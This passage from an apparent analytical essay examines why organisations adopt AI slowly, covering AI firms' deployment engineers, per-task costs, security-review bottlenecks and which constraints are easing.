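OpenAI's description of a typical project matches three of the four explanations for slow adoption. Its engineers first address the mapping problem by looking for where AI would create the most value. They then choose a few processes with the customer's managers, redesign them and connect the models to the customer's data and controls. OpenAI evidently thinks many customers cannot do this alone. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) suggests that competition may come to depend more on whether businesses can use AI systems than on how smart those systems are.

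But Patel could argue that a model as capable as a good employee would install itself. AI companies also have commercial reasons to send engineers to help customers set up their models, since customers are less likely to switch suppliers once their processes run on one model.

The three ventures also total only about $6.5 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to computing, by Mowshowitz's account. The companies are still investing in better and more widely used models, but the ratio does not show how they rank the two problems, because much of the computing will serve customers rather than train new models.

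A few hundred engineers also cannot reach many organisations. The investment and consulting partners in OpenAI's venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. If 300 engineers worked in teams of five and each project took six months, they would need almost 17 years to complete one project at every business. A council or a school would probably wait even longer, unless the engineers' methods become cheap enough to copy.

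### Costs that grow as agents do more

Cheaper AI does not always reduce an organisation's bill. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that gives the model over 67% more tasks still pays more in total (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). At the software company that doubled its code changes, monthly spending per developer on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months.

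Ordinary office work costs much less. Rijo reports that using Claude's business version for work other than coding costs employers under $75 a month per user on average. If staff cost $50 an hour, each user has to save about five minutes a day to cover that. The usage charge is therefore unlikely to stop most offices from adopting AI, though a council that gave agents thousands of cases a day could face a bill more like a software company's.

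Some customers seem unwilling to pay for the most capable model. Willison (2026) links to a Financial Times report from August that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. These customers may find the best model too expensive, or a cheaper one may already do everything their organisation is ready to use AI for. In the second case, a better model would not speed up adoption.

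More capable AI can also add to security work. Within weeks, one of Anthropic's models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and the company reports that the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Alberta's survey of its code presumably gave its engineers a similar list. This work is useful and nobody could have done it before, but it takes time from the specialists who must also approve a new agent's access to an organisation's records.

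AI can do part of the checking. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change to its code, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot service. In a benefits office, where a mistake can cost someone their rent money, managers would need far better results before letting AI replace the supervisor's check.

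### Which constraints are easing

The shortage of programmers is easing, and the cost of replacing old software is probably falling with it. Alberta's working systems and the success of non-programmers with Claude Code both suggest this. The direction of change is fairly certain, but the size of the savings is uncertain because nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the tools or from officials who chose them. An independent audit of Alberta's two systems after a few years of use would be better evidence than further announcements.

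Staff also need to know less about how to use the tools than they did, though they still need to understand the work itself about as well as before. It is less clear whether organisations are getting better at finding uses for AI. The share of British businesses that consider it irrelevant has fallen, but AI companies are hiring many engineers to look for uses, which suggests that many customers cannot find them alone.

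Little evidence suggests that better models have sped up approvals, contracts or decisions about responsibility. A good model might have helped the English hospital networks read their bids, but it could not have given a network the authority to sign on behalf of its trusts. Checking agents' output is becoming a tighter limit in software, where agents produce the most, and other offices can expect the same if they start to use agents on that scale.

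These judgements rest on less than a year of evidence about the newest models, and many organisations plan their budgets further ahead than that. Some effects of the models released in late 2026 will not appear until 2027 or later, so it is too early to choose between Patel's prediction and Narayanan and Kapoor's.
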